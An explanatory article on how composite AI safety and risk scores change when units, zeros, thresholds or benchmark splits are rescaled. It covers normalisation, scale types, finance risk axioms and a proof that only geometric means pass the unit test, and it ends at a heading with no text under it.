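# How aggregate AI risk and safety scores should behave when benchmarks, thresholds or compute units are rescaled

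## What is an aggregate safety score, and what does rescaling it mean?

An aggregate safety score, or composite, is a single number computed from several separate results about an AI system, called components. The components might be the share of harmful requests the system complies with, its score on a virology test, and the length of task it can finish without help. Statisticians made composites for countries long before anyone made them for AI models. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) cites a review that lists more than 160. Readers can take in one number more easily than twenty, but the handbook warns that a badly built composite can mislead policy makers.

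Each component is measured in some unit or on some scale, and often another would work as well. Task length can be recorded in hours or minutes, and a grade can run from F to A or from 1 to 5. Rescaling means expressing the same measurements in different numbers, without any change to the measured system. Under some common ways of combining results, rescaling can change a verdict such as "model B is riskier than model A", although one would expect the verdict to stay the same.

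Several organisations publish aggregate risk or safety scores for AI. The Center for AI Safety ranks leading models on a Risk Index, which, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, averages the scores from six tests of hazardous behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. EuroSafeAI's Systemic Risk Index instead gives safer models higher scores. It condenses 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one score and a letter grade, as its developers, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, describe in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026). Some aggregates include other aggregates. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which grades companies, lists two composites among its indicators, Stanford's HELM Safety and the TrustLLM benchmark.

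Emmerson and colleagues' intended readers are journalists, policy analysts and the general public. Business readers see such scores in the trade press. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) treated the company grades as a matter of vendor governance and cautioned that they do not certify how safely any individual model performs in production. When Emmerson and colleagues surveyed 21 people who had explored their dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent. The sample is small and the answers are self-reports, but readers who are unsure what a score does not represent are unlikely to check which units went into it.

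### Four steps from results to a score

Whoever builds an aggregate score measures each component by running tests and recording the result, then normalises, weights and combines the results.

Normalising converts the components to a common range. The OECD handbook recommends it to avoid "adding up apples and oranges" and describes many methods. The builder can replace each result with its rank, or compute a z-score by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Min-max normalisation subtracts the lowest result and divides by the range, so that every result falls between 0 and 1. The builder can also divide each result by that of a reference case, such as the best performer. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), a comparison of benchmarking set-ups for language models, explains that tasks differ in the score that guessing earns and in the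 range their metric reaches, so a few tasks may dominate a plain average if results are not normalised. It also notes that z-scores and min-max scores have no absolute interpretation, because they show how a model compares with the others in the sample and no longer show how many questions it got right.

Weighting fixes how much each component counts. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for the governance of robots and other embodied agents, writes its composite out in full:

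GovScore = α·G_cap + β·G_rec + γ·G_evo + δ·G_acct

The four G terms are scores for families of metrics, and each has a weight of 0.25 unless a user changes it. Including the weights inside the families, there are 22 numbers to choose, and the paper acknowledges that they have not been calibrated against data. Equal weights are still weights, as the OECD handbook stresses, because they imply that every component is worth the same. Their effect also depends on how the builder divides the material into components. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates model ability from average scores on many benchmarks, concedes that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty effectively doubles its weight, although the answers to the questions do not change.

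Combining turns the weighted components into one number. The simplest way is to add them, which gives an arithmetic mean, but a builder can also multiply them or keep only the worst. Addition allows compensation, meaning that a good result on one component makes up for a bad result on another. How good the first result must be to offset the second depends on both the weights and the units, so changing the units can alter the outcome.

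### Two models, in hours and in minutes

In an invented example, model A complies with 10% of harmful requests and can complete tasks that would take a skilled person 4 hours, while model B complies with 20% and can complete 1-hour tasks. A higher number means more risk on both components, since a more compliant model helps with harmful requests more often and a more capable one gives more useful help. The aggregate score is the equally weighted average of the two components, without normalisation.

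| How the components are written | Model A | Model B | Looks riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance in per cent, time in hours | (10 + 4) / 2 = 7 | (20 + 1) / 2 = 10.5 | B |
| Compliance in per cent, time in minutes | (10 + 240) / 2 = 125 | (20 + 60) / 2 = 40 | A |
| Compliance as a fraction, time in hours | (0.1 + 4) / 2 = 2.05 | (0.2 + 1) / 2 = 0.6 | A |

The rows use the same test results for both models but weight the components differently. Averaging percentages with hours treats one more hour of task length as being as bad as one more percentage point of compliance, though the person doing it may not notice. When task length is in minutes, one more minute counts as much as one percentage point, so A's longer tasks weigh sixty times as heavily as before.

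The tipping point is easy to find. A leads by 3 hours of task length and B leads by 10 points of compliance, and the two gaps cancel when 3 hours make 10 units of time, so when the unit is 18 minutes. With any shorter unit A looks riskier, with any longer one B does. Nothing about the two models singles out 18 minutes as the right place for the verdict to turn. (A geometric mean, which multiplies the two components and takes the square root, puts A on top in every row.)

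A careful builder would not add raw minutes to raw percentages, as this example does. Normalising the components first would prevent this reversal, but it does not prevent every reversal. Whether it works depends on the kind of scale each component is on.

### Scale types and admissible transformations

The most common classification of scales goes back to the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens, who sorted them in 1946 by the changes that preserve their information. Such a change, called an admissible transformation, is a rescaling that turns one acceptable version of a scale into another. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) defines ordinal, interval and ratio scales by their admissible transformations. The remaining type, the absolute scale, allows no change.

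| Scale type | Admissible transformations | AI example | A statement that survives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function | a letter grade | "A has the better grade" |
| Interval | ax + b, with a > 0 | a latent ability score | "the gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C" |
| Ratio | ax, with a > 0 | task length in minutes | "A's tasks are four times as long as B's" |
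| Absolute | none | a count of failures | "the model failed 12 times" |

Letter grades convey only order. Suppose one model earns an A and an F, and another earns two Cs. If the grades are coded from 1 to 5, both models average 3. Recoding the A as 10 preserves the order of the grades but raises the first model's average to 5.5, while the second's stays at 3. *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (2009) concludes more generally that a sensible aggregate of scores on a common ordinal scale can use only operations that depend on order, such as taking a median.

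A latent ability score is one that a statistical model infers from the pattern of a system's right and wrong answers. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) uses it as the AI example of an interval scale, because differences between scores are meaningful but the zero is arbitrary. Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit is also an interval scale, and the OECD handbook uses it to show how normalisation can fail. Its composite for an imaginary country A averages temperature and humidity after dividing each by the leading country's value. From 2003 to 2004, the composite rises from 0.94872 to 0.94875 if temperature is in Celsius, but falls from 0.96477 to 0.96452 if it is in Fahrenheit. Dividing by the leader's value cancels a multiplier, since ax/ay equals x/y, but not an added constant such as the 32 in the Fahrenheit conversion. Dividing every model's latent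 ability score by the best model's score would cause the same problem.

Claims about percentage growth assume a ratio scale, which is a scale with a true zero. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the highest value reached so far on its Risk Index rose over a year by 31% for cyber offence and by 50% for loss of control. Changing the index's unit would not affect these percentages, but moving its zero would. For example, if 10 points were added to every score on an index, a rise from 20 to 30 (50%) would become a rise from 30 to 40 (33%). Such percentages are therefore informative only if the index's zero is not arbitrary.

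A count involves no choice of unit, and neither does a failure rate, since it is one count divided by another. But writing the rate as a percentage or a decimal can reintroduce a unit. In the third row of the example with models A and B, writing 10% as 0.1 was enough to reverse the result of the comparison.

The scale type also depends on what we take the number to measure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates descriptive statements from evaluative ones. If one attack method gets past a model's safeguards in 65% of attempts and another in 40%, it is descriptive to say that the first succeeds more often, but calling it superior is an evaluative claim that needs further support. Similarly, if the compliance rate is used only to describe how often models comply, it is on an absolute scale, and model B complies twice as often as model A.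 As a measure of danger, the rate may be no better than ordinal, so it may not show that B is twice as dangerous.

Not everyone accepts that scale types should govern which calculations people do. Stevens listed the statistics permitted for each type, and *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), a paper on how to evaluate search engines, describes the dispute that followed. One critic, Gaito, argued that these restrictions belong to measurement theory and not to statistics, where what matters is whether the data meet assumptions such as a normal distribution. Under the paper's own advice, a researcher with ordinal data may run a test that strictly needs a ratio scale and report a significant effect, but should not claim that the effect is twice as big as another. A similar approach seems right for aggregates. Averaging letter grades does no harm unless someone uses the average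 to reach a conclusion that would be reversed if the same grades were coded with different numbers.

### Rescaling and real change

A change is a rescaling if someone can calculate the new numbers from the old results with a formula, without running the model again. Converting hours to minutes meets this test. Swapping in new tasks, replacing the model or deploying it in a new setting does not, because someone has to run the tests again and the underlying facts may differ.

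With AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools, a real change in what a score measures is easy to miss. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) points out that a leaderboard evaluates a whole configuration, including the base model, the scaffold (the software around the model that lets it take actions), the tools, the stopping rule and the budget. If the scaffold or the mix of tasks changes, the score estimates a different quantity under the same name. Similarly, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, note that DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, depends on the benchmark as well as the system, and extrapolates poorly even to other mathematical benchmarks. An aggregate score should respond to changes of this kind.

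Two published scores can disagree for reasons unrelated to units. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another assessor, reverses their order, with Meta at 5% and Google DeepMind at 20%. No increasing function can reverse an ordering, so rescaling can't explain the disagreement. The paper attributes it to the assessments measuring different dimensions of safety practice.

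Some conversions work in only one direction. Someone with a grade table can turn a score of 73.5 into a B+ but cannot recover 73.5 from the B+. Because the conversion loses information, it is not an admissible transformation of the original score.

### What has to stay the same

A score is invariant under a stated rescaling if some property of it stays the same, and the kind of invariance depends on the property. Invariance of value, the strictest kind, requires the number itself to stay the same. Task length lacks it, since 4 hours becomes 240 minutes, but this is harmless. Invariance of ordering requires only that A stays above B. Task length has it, because 240 minutes exceeds 60 just as 4 hours exceeds 1. The plain average of task length and compliance does not, because switching from hours to minutes can put B above A.

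A threshold verdict states whether a score is above or below a set limit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and a quantitative threshold is a number on some scale. For a single component, changing the unit doesn't change the verdict as long as the threshold is converted too. If a limit of 2 hours is rewritten as 120 minutes, A is still over it and B is still under it.

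Switching from hours to minutes reverses the order of A and B, but it doesn't always change which models are over the danger line. If the line for their plain average is 5, both models are over it in hours (7 for A and 10.5 for B) and in minutes (125 and 40). If the line is 10, only B is over it in hours, but both are in minutes. Converting the line can't fix this, because the change of unit multiplied one component by 60 and left the other alone, so the average has no single conversion factor. No line in minutes can put only B over it, because A scores higher than B in minutes.

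## Which changes of scale should a sound score ignore?

If we call it a defect that models A and B changed places when hours became minutes, we are assuming that a sound score ignores the unit of time. The same question arises for several other changes. Perrier points out that reliability engineering and quantitative risk analysis have powerful tools to offer AI evaluation, but that these tools need variables with known scale types and invariance conditions. People who build an aggregate score should therefore be able to say which changes don't affect the conclusions drawn from it. Anyone with the test results and a spreadsheet can check the properties below without rerunning a model.

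| Property | Change to make | The score passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Unit invariance | Multiply one component by the same positive number for every model | the models keep their order |
| Origin invariance | Add the same constant to one component for every model | the models keep their order |
| Invariance to increasing transformations | Replace one component's values with any others in the same order | the models keep their order |
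| Invariance to splitting | Divide one benchmark into two similar halves and enter both as components | the models keep their order |
| Independence from other models | Add or remove a third model | A and B keep their order |
| Agreement between failures and passes | Replace every failure rate x with the pass rate 100 − x | the order reverses exactly |
| Threshold equivariance | Convert the score and its threshold with the same formula | the same models are over the threshold |

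### Units, zeros and orderings

The case for unit invariance is that changing the unit changes nothing about the models, and that someone building a score could otherwise choose the unit that favours a particular model. Some published measures have this property. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a paper on whether an agent's model or its scaffold causes its failures, defines a measure called Fit that stays the same when a benchmark's scores are multiplied by a positive number. For another measure, the paper first divides one benchmark's scores by 100 to match the 0–1 scales of the others.

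The test requires only that the ordering stay the same. Requiring the score's value to stay the same would be too strict, because the formula receives identical numbers whether someone has rewritten 1 hour as 60 minutes or the model has really gone from 1-hour tasks to 60-hour ones. Chojecki (2025) encounters this problem in *Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space*. His axioms for scoring an agent's autonomy require the score to ignore the units of resources such as time, tokens and money, but he drops this requirement for his worked formula, which subtracts a penalty for resource use. He notes that the penalty could instead depend only on the proportions in which an agent uses its resources, but that it would then ignore absolute limits. An agent that needed ten times as much of every resource would receive the same penalty.

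Origin invariance matters for scales with an arbitrary zero, such as latent ability. Suppose model A has an ability score of 1 and completes 9-hour tasks, while model B has a score of 4 and completes 4-hour tasks. Multiplying the two components gives 9 for A and 16 for B. If the ability scale had started 10 points lower, the ability scores would be 11 and 14 and the products 99 and 56, so A would rank first instead of B. A plain average keeps the same ranking because moving the zero raises every model's average by the same amount. The argument against requiring origin invariance is that some scales have a real zero. Going from 2% harmful answers to 1% halves their number, while going from 50% to 49% hardly changes it, yet a plain average treats the two improvements alike.

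Invariance to any increasing transformation is a much stronger requirement. Suppose model A complies with 81% of harmful requests on one test and 4% on another, while model B complies with 36% on both. The averages are 42.5% and 36%, so A looks riskier. If compliance is only an ordinal measure of danger, the square roots of the rates are equally valid, and they average 0.55 for A and 0.60 for B, which reverses the ranking.

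*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives the main argument for the demand. Its example is a pentathlon whose events include cycling (scored by speed), basketball (by baskets) and synchronised swimming (by a mixture of technique and artistry). If each event counts only as a vote ranking the competitors, nobody has to convert baskets into seconds.

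If a score's ranking of models stays the same under any increasing transformation of its components, the score ignores the sizes of gaps. Suppose a model's compliance with requests about nerve agents rises from 1% to 40%, while its two rivals stay at 0% and 50% and all other results are unchanged. The model is still second on that test, and the order on every other test is the same. The new results are therefore an increasing transformation of the old ones, so the score must rank the models as it did before. This is a serious loss for a safety score, worth accepting only if the component carries no information beyond order.

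### Splitting a benchmark in two

Suppose model A fails 20% of a chemistry test and 50% of a cyber test, while model B fails 40% and 35%. A averages 35% and B averages 37.5%, so B looks riskier. If the score's builder enters the cyber test as two halves with the same failure rates, A averages 40% and B about 36.7%, so A looks riskier.

Pooling all the questions and counting failures avoids this, because the count doesn't depend on which benchmark a question belongs to. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposes using question-level results to fix its own failure on this test, though many benchmarks do not provide them. But pooling gives a long benchmark more influence than a short one. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, object that a uniform average over questions implicitly treats every question as equally valuable.

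Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proposed Nash averaging in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. The method ignores exact copies of tasks and of agents. It sets up a game in which one player chooses a mix of agents and the other chooses the mix of tasks that is hardest for those agents. Each task's weight is its share of the mix at equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing their mix. If a task appears twice, the two copies share the weight of the original. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) explains that evaluators can then include all their data without curating it first.

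The choice of weights can change a study's main conclusion. Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 agents on 54 Atari environments and found that human players tied for first place with the best agents. They concluded that earlier reports of better-than-human performance reflected a collection skewed towards games that suited the agents. Although the method ignores copies, it still depends on the units of each game's scores, so they first had to normalise those scores to between 0 and 1.

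Lanctot and colleagues reject invariance to task copies. If repeating a task never matters, they argue, evaluators have no way to mark one task as more important than another. If a score's builder entered a pathogen test twice because it mattered twice as much, the second entry would have no effect. Lanctot and colleagues also object that Nash averaging may judge agents on only a few tasks even when results from many are available. Balduzzi and colleagues themselves list the user's loss of control over the weights as a limitation.

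Two halves of a benchmark are also rarely exact copies, since they contain different questions. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, call protection against exact copies very brittle, because a little noise removes the guarantee. They derive weights from the distances between tasks, so the builder must choose a measure of similarity. Even then, some reasonable requirements conflict. Suppose one task stands alone, three others are close together, and each group must receive half the weight however many tasks it holds. If the three are equally far from each other, each gets 1/6. If two of them almost coincide, those two count as one task and get 1/8 each, and the third gets 1/4. Both patterns are still possible when all three are almost identical, so tiny differences between them can double a task's weight. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore adopt a weaker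 rule, under which adding a near-copy may noticeably change the weights only of tasks within a set distance of it.

### Other models on the list

Adding a third model to a table does not rescale the results for A and B, but under min-max normalisation it can change their scores in a similar way and even reverse which of the two looks riskier. Suppose A has 10% compliance and 4 hours, and B has 20% and 1 hour. If the third model has 60% and 1 hour, A averages 0.5 and B 0.1. If it has 15% and 31 hours instead, A averages 0.05 and B 0.5.

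Ratings built from contests between models are also sensitive to duplicates. Elo, a system from chess that evaluators also use for language models, turns wins and losses into one number per player. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. When the list includes ten copies of B, Elo gives A only a 63.1% chance of beating C. Nash averaging ignores exact copies, but Lanctot and colleagues warn that it can be highly sensitive to which distinct agents are included.

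It is hard to see why the danger of model A relative to model B should depend on which other models are on the market. A score avoids this dependence automatically if the builder calculates it from each model's own results, with weights and ranges fixed in advance. The serious objection to requiring this independence applies to scores built from rankings, where Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that it cannot always be combined with a few other modest requirements. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) takes up the theorem for benchmarks.

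### Failures, passes and thresholds

A builder can report the same test as a failure rate or a pass rate. Suppose A fails 1% of one test and 49% of another, while B fails 20% of both. The geometric mean of the failure rates is 7% for A and 20% for B, so A looks safer. The geometric mean of the pass rates is about 71% for A and 80% for B, so B looks safer. The test results are the same in both cases, which is a strong reason to want a score that ranks A and B the same way. A builder may still choose failure rates deliberately, because a drop from 2% to 1% halves the harmful answers but looks trivial as a rise from 98% to 99%. That choice is a judgement about harm, and the builder should say so.

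Threshold equivariance is hard to argue against, since it only requires that a limit of 2 hours become 120 minutes when task lengths are converted from hours to minutes. Chojecki builds this into the normal form of his axioms. He replaces each task score with its position in the distribution of scores, which removes the effect of any increasing transformation, and he applies the same function to the task's threshold. The practical risk is that someone changes the scale without converting the threshold.

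### What a score must respond to

A score that gives every model 50 passes all seven tests but is useless. A risk score must also rise, and a safety score must fall, when harm becomes more frequent or more severe, or when more people are exposed to it. This can be tested by making one result worse for one model and checking that that model's score moves in the right direction.

Many benchmarks measure only how often a model fails. Suppose two models each give a harmful answer in one conversation out of 10,000. If one has 10 million conversations a month and the other has 100 million, the first gives 1,000 harmful answers a month and the second gives 10,000, yet they have the same failure rate. A failure rate also counts help with a phishing email and help with a pathogen as one failure each, unless the benchmark's builder weights them by severity.

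Some invariant methods respond only weakly to changes in results. Fit, the measure in *When Agents Fail*, cannot fall when a scaffold's own joint score improves and the others stay fixed, but a constant score also meets that condition. Nash averaging can give a task zero weight, so a worse result on that task doesn't change the average. Berriaud and Wattenhofer rule this out with an axiom that every task must have positive weight.

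A penalty for unevenness can even move a score in the wrong direction. Chojecki requires his autonomy score to rise with success only if the agent's results do not become more uneven across families of tasks and its costs do not increase. That suits a measure of general ability, but in a risk score, the same kind of penalty could lower the score of a model that became far more dangerous in a single field.

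### Four axioms from finance

Financial mathematicians have studied the same combination of requirements. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) calls a risk measure coherent if it has four properties. In the version for losses, X and Y are uncertain losses, c is a certain loss and ρ is the risk measure.

| Axiom | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | if X ≤ Y in every outcome, ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y) | larger losses never mean less risk |
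| Translation invariance | ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c | a certain extra loss of c adds c to the risk |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for λ ≥ 0 | doubling every loss doubles the risk |
| Subadditivity | ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y) | holding two risks together is no worse than their sum |

Monotonicity applies directly to AI. If one model does at least as much harm as another in every circumstance, its score should not be better. Translation invariance makes sense if the score is in a unit of harm, such as deaths, so that ten certain extra deaths add ten to the score. It has no clear meaning on an index from 0 to 100. It also comes from finance, where the risk is the amount of money that would make a position acceptable (Föllmer and Weber, 2015, *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*). A bank can set aside capital to cover a loss, but there is no equivalent reserve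 for deaths.

Positive homogeneity requires that multiplying every loss by a positive number λ also multiplies the score by λ. This is harmless if λ only converts units, such as deaths into thousands of deaths. It is harder to justify if λ represents real growth, as in *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015), which interprets the axiom to mean that doubling a portfolio doubles its risk. Föllmer and Weber consider this questionable for coherent measures, because an acceptable position would remain acceptable however large it became. Their argument relies on calling a position acceptable when its risk is zero or less, which is possible in finance because profits offset losses. If AI harm is judged against a fixed limit above zero, a large enough deployment would still exceed the limit. The remaining objection is that harm may not grow in proportion to scale. For example, a hospital system may cope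 with one cyberattack but collapse under ten at once.

Subadditivity expresses the idea that diversification should not increase risk. Value at Risk, the usual measure in banking, violates it. In one formulation, a position is acceptable if the probability of a loss is below a limit. If the limit is 5% and two AI models each have a 4% chance of causing a disaster, in circumstances that never coincide, a regulator who checks the models one at a time would approve both, even though the chance of at least one disaster is 8%. Value at Risk also doesn't measure the size of losses beyond its loss threshold. Conditional Value at Risk, the average loss in the worst cases, is coherent and does account for their size.

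There are two main objections to subadditivity for AI. The first is that a model that finds software flaws and another that writes attacks may do more damage together than apart, so the sum of their separate scores is not a reliable upper bound on the joint risk. This does not strictly violate the axiom, because the joint harm is then no longer X + Y. The second objection does violate it: someone who thinks two simultaneous disasters are more than twice as bad as one, perhaps because society could recover from only one, would want the joint score to exceed the sum of the separate scores.

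Such a person can use a convex risk measure, a weaker class that *The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures* (2022) traces to the view that homogeneity is too restrictive. Convexity requires that a mixture of two positions be no riskier than the weighted average of their risks:

ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λρ(X) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y), for λ between 0 and 1

For a measure with ρ(0) = 0 that satisfies the first two axioms, any two of convexity, homogeneity and subadditivity imply the third. A convex measure that is not homogeneous therefore cannot be subadditive. Föllmer and Weber add that convex measures can handle disputed probabilities, because they amount to taking the worst expected loss over several probability models, with a penalty for the less plausible ones. This makes them attractive for AI catastrophes, whose probabilities experts cannot estimate from past data. But scarce data is also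 a problem for these measures, because they respond strongly to rare, extreme losses. Some finance researchers would rather return to Value at Risk for robustness, but that would hide the cases AI safety is most concerned about.

### When the components share a unit

The finance axioms allow losses to be added freely because all of them are in money. Unit invariance assumes that someone may change one component's unit without changing the others. The right approach depends on whether the components are commensurable, meaning that they measure amounts of the same thing in one real unit.

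Suppose an analyst estimates the expected number of deaths per year from each model (each possible death toll multiplied by its probability, then summed). Model A has 100 from biological misuse and 1 from cyberattacks, and model B has 20 from each. The totals are 101 and 40, so A is more dangerous. A geometric mean passes the unit test but gives 10 for A and 20 for B, which ranks them wrongly, so its invariance is a fault here. A score doesn't need to be invariant to writing only the cyber deaths in thousandths of a death, because adding them to the other deaths would then be an arithmetic mistake. The builder may still convert both components into thousands of deaths, since that multiplies every total by the same number.

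Money can also serve as the common unit, given an exchange rate. If a model's expected harm is 2 deaths and $5 million of damage, a value of $10 million per life makes the total $25 million. A different value per life would change the total and could also change the ranking. It should, because the rate expresses a judgement about what matters. The demand for invariance to separate rescaling arises when nobody can defend such a rate and the choice of units sets it by accident.

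Expressing component scores as percentages does not put them on a common scale. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, reports that the model Gemma-4 scores 45.7% on RedSage-Bench when software extracts the answer from the model's written response, and 86.6% when the evaluator uses the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. If two ways of scoring one test can differ by 41 points, there is little reason to assume that a point on that test equals a point on a test of biological knowledge or deception.

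In practice, only some components may be convertible to a common unit. An analyst might be able to express fraud, ransomware and data theft in dollars and add them, but have no defensible rate for converting between dollars and a model's tendency to deceive its developers. Adding the dollar amounts is right, but the unit test applies when their total is combined with the measure of deception.

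## Which averages survive a change of units?

A total in dollars and a measure of deception have no common unit, so a builder can change the unit of one without changing the other. Converting task length from hours to minutes reversed the ranking of models A and B under the plain average but not under the geometric mean. If every component is positive and the score meets a few mild conditions, a geometric mean is the only kind of average that can pass the unit test.

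Economists proved this while studying how to combine the welfare of many people into one judgement about society. In the framework Amartya Sen set out in 1970, each person assigns a number to every possible state of affairs, and the economist looks for rules that rank those states the same way after the numbers are rescaled. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, point out that the theory also covers decisions with several objectives, and Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, applied it to measures of pollution. For an AI score, each component takes the place of a person.

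Real pollution data also show that a change of units can reverse the direction of a plain average. In *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, Welsch combines two Dutch pollution measures for 1980 and 1985. Sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. Their plain average falls from 258 to 255, so the environment seems to have improved. But a kiloton of phosphorus over-fertilises water and soil about as much as ten kilotons of nitrogen, so an analyst could equally report the phosphorus figures as 3,060 and 3,100 kilotons of nitrogen equivalent. The average then rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean falls by 1.8% with either unit.

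### Why only the geometric mean passes

Call one model's list of results a profile, and suppose that all results are positive numbers. The proof needs four conditions:

- The score ranks any two profiles, and does so consistently: if x ranks above y and y above z, then x ranks above z.
- Raising any one component, with the others fixed, raises the score.
- The ranking is continuous, which means that if one profile ranks above another, a small enough change to either does not reverse them.
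- The score passes the unit test, whichever component the builder rescales.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. Replace every result by its logarithm. Multiplying a component by 60 adds log 60 to its logarithm, so a change of unit becomes a shift. Since the builder may shift each component separately, adding the same list of numbers to two profiles never changes which of them ranks higher.
2. For any profile z (now in logarithms), there is exactly one number t such that z ranks level with the profile (t, t, …, t). If t is smaller than every entry of z, the equal profile ranks below z, and if t is larger than every entry, it ranks above. As t grows, the equal profile climbs, and continuity stops it from jumping past z without drawing level. Call this number t(z). A higher t(z) means a higher rank, so t(z) contains everything there is to know about the ranking.
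3. This number is additive, meaning that t(z + y) = t(z) + t(y). Profile z ranks level with the profile whose entries all equal t(z). Add y to both, and they are still level. Now y itself ranks level with the profile whose entries all equal t(y). Add t(z) to every entry of both, and these are still level too. Putting the two facts together, z + y ranks level with the profile whose entries all equal t(z) + t(y).
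4. An additive function doubles when its input doubles and halves when its input halves, and the same goes for every fraction. Continuity extends this to all other multiples, so t is linear: t(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ. Each weight is positive, because raising a component raises the score. The weights add up to 1, because the profile (1, 1, …, 1) has t = 1.
5. Undo the logarithms. A weighted sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product of powers, so the score must rank models by

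x₁^w₁ · x₂^w₂ · … · xₙ^wₙ

which is a weighted geometric mean. Every such mean passes the test, since multiplying component i by b multiplies all the models' scores by the same number, b^wᵢ. An upper limit on a component, such as 100% for a failure rate, offers no way out, because a change of unit by a small enough factor brings any two profiles under the limit.

d'Aspremont and Gevers reach the same theorem by starting from the corresponding result for sums and taking exponentials. They add that if the components are interchangeable, so that swapping two results never matters, all the weights are equal. They also use a theorem by Kevin Roberts to drop continuity from a related result, but the formula then settles only those comparisons in which it gives the two sides different values, and leaves the ties open.

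With equal weights, models A and B score √(10 × 4) ≈ 6.32 and √(20 × 1) ≈ 4.47 when task length is in hours, and about 48.99 and 34.64 when it is in minutes. A's score is 1.41 times B's in both units. But the theorem determines only the order of the models, so it would be a mistake to report that A is 41% riskier. Multiplying the two components without taking the square root ranks every pair of models the same way, yet it makes A's score twice B's.

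The geometric mean also leaves the choice of weights open. If compliance has weight w and task length has weight 1 − w, the ratio of A's score to B's is 2^(2 − 3w), so A looks riskier only when w is below two thirds. People can at least argue about a weight, unlike the plain average's turning point of 18 minutes. For example, equal weights imply that halving a model's compliance exactly offsets doubling its task length, and an expert on misuse can say whether that seems reasonable.

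### What other kinds of scale allow

The unit test assumes that each quantity being averaged has a true zero and its own unit. Other averages pass under different assumptions about which rescalings are legitimate. The table combines the results Welsch tabulates for interval and ratio scales with those for ordinal scales.

| What the builder may change | What a continuous score can be | Why |
|---|---|---|
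| Each unit separately; zeros fixed, values positive | A weighted geometric mean | The proof above |
| Each zero separately; one common unit | A weighted arithmetic mean | The same proof, without the logarithms |
| Each unit and each zero separately | One component, which decides everything | It must be a weighted arithmetic mean, and changing one unit alters the balance of the weights unless only one weight is above zero |
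| One common unit and one common zero | A weighted arithmetic mean, or a mean that gives more weight to the worse results | The builder can compare levels across components |
| One common unit; zeros fixed | Any score whose ranking survives multiplying all components by the same number | Separate changes are no longer legitimate |
| One common ordinal scale; components interchangeable | The result in one ranked position, such as the worst | Explained below |
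| Each ordinal scale separately | One component, which decides everything | These changes include separate changes of unit and zero |

In the rows where one component or one position determines the score, the score meets a weaker condition than the second one in the proof. It rises when every component rises, but it may stay the same when only some of them rise. If every component must always count, no continuous score is possible in those rows.

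The row for a common ordinal scale applies when, for instance, experts rate several hazards on the same severity scale and only the order of the ratings means anything. Step 2 of the proof still works, so each profile ranks level with one whose entries all equal some number t. If t were not one of the profile's own ratings, someone could stretch the scale so that t moved and those ratings did not. The profile would then have to rank level with both the profile whose entries all equal the old t and the one whose entries all equal the new t, which is impossible, so t is always one of the ratings. Stretching can turn any profile of distinct ratings into any other with the hazards in the same order, so t is always the rating in the same position, such as the worst or the middle one. Louis Gevers and Kevin Roberts established results of this type around 1980.

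A drawback of taking the worst rating is that a model with one hazard rated 5 and four rated 1 ties with a model whose hazards are all rated 5. Ties can be broken by comparing the second-worst ratings, then the third-worst, and so on. Economists call this rule leximin. D'Aspremont and Gevers show that it follows from invariance to common ordinal rescaling together with a few other requirements, including that every component counts and that components on which two options are equal do not affect their comparison. But leximin is not continuous, because the slightest difference in the worst rating outweighs any differences in the others.

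More averages are possible when the components share a unit and a zero. For two components, d'Aspremont and Gevers describe scores whose weights depend on which result is higher. A builder could give 80% of the weight to a model's worse result and 20% to its better one. This keeps some of the caution of looking only at the worse result while still counting the better one, and the score changes smoothly. The weighting makes sense only if a 30 on one component is comparable with a 30 on the other, because otherwise neither result can be called worse.

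### Components on different kinds of scale

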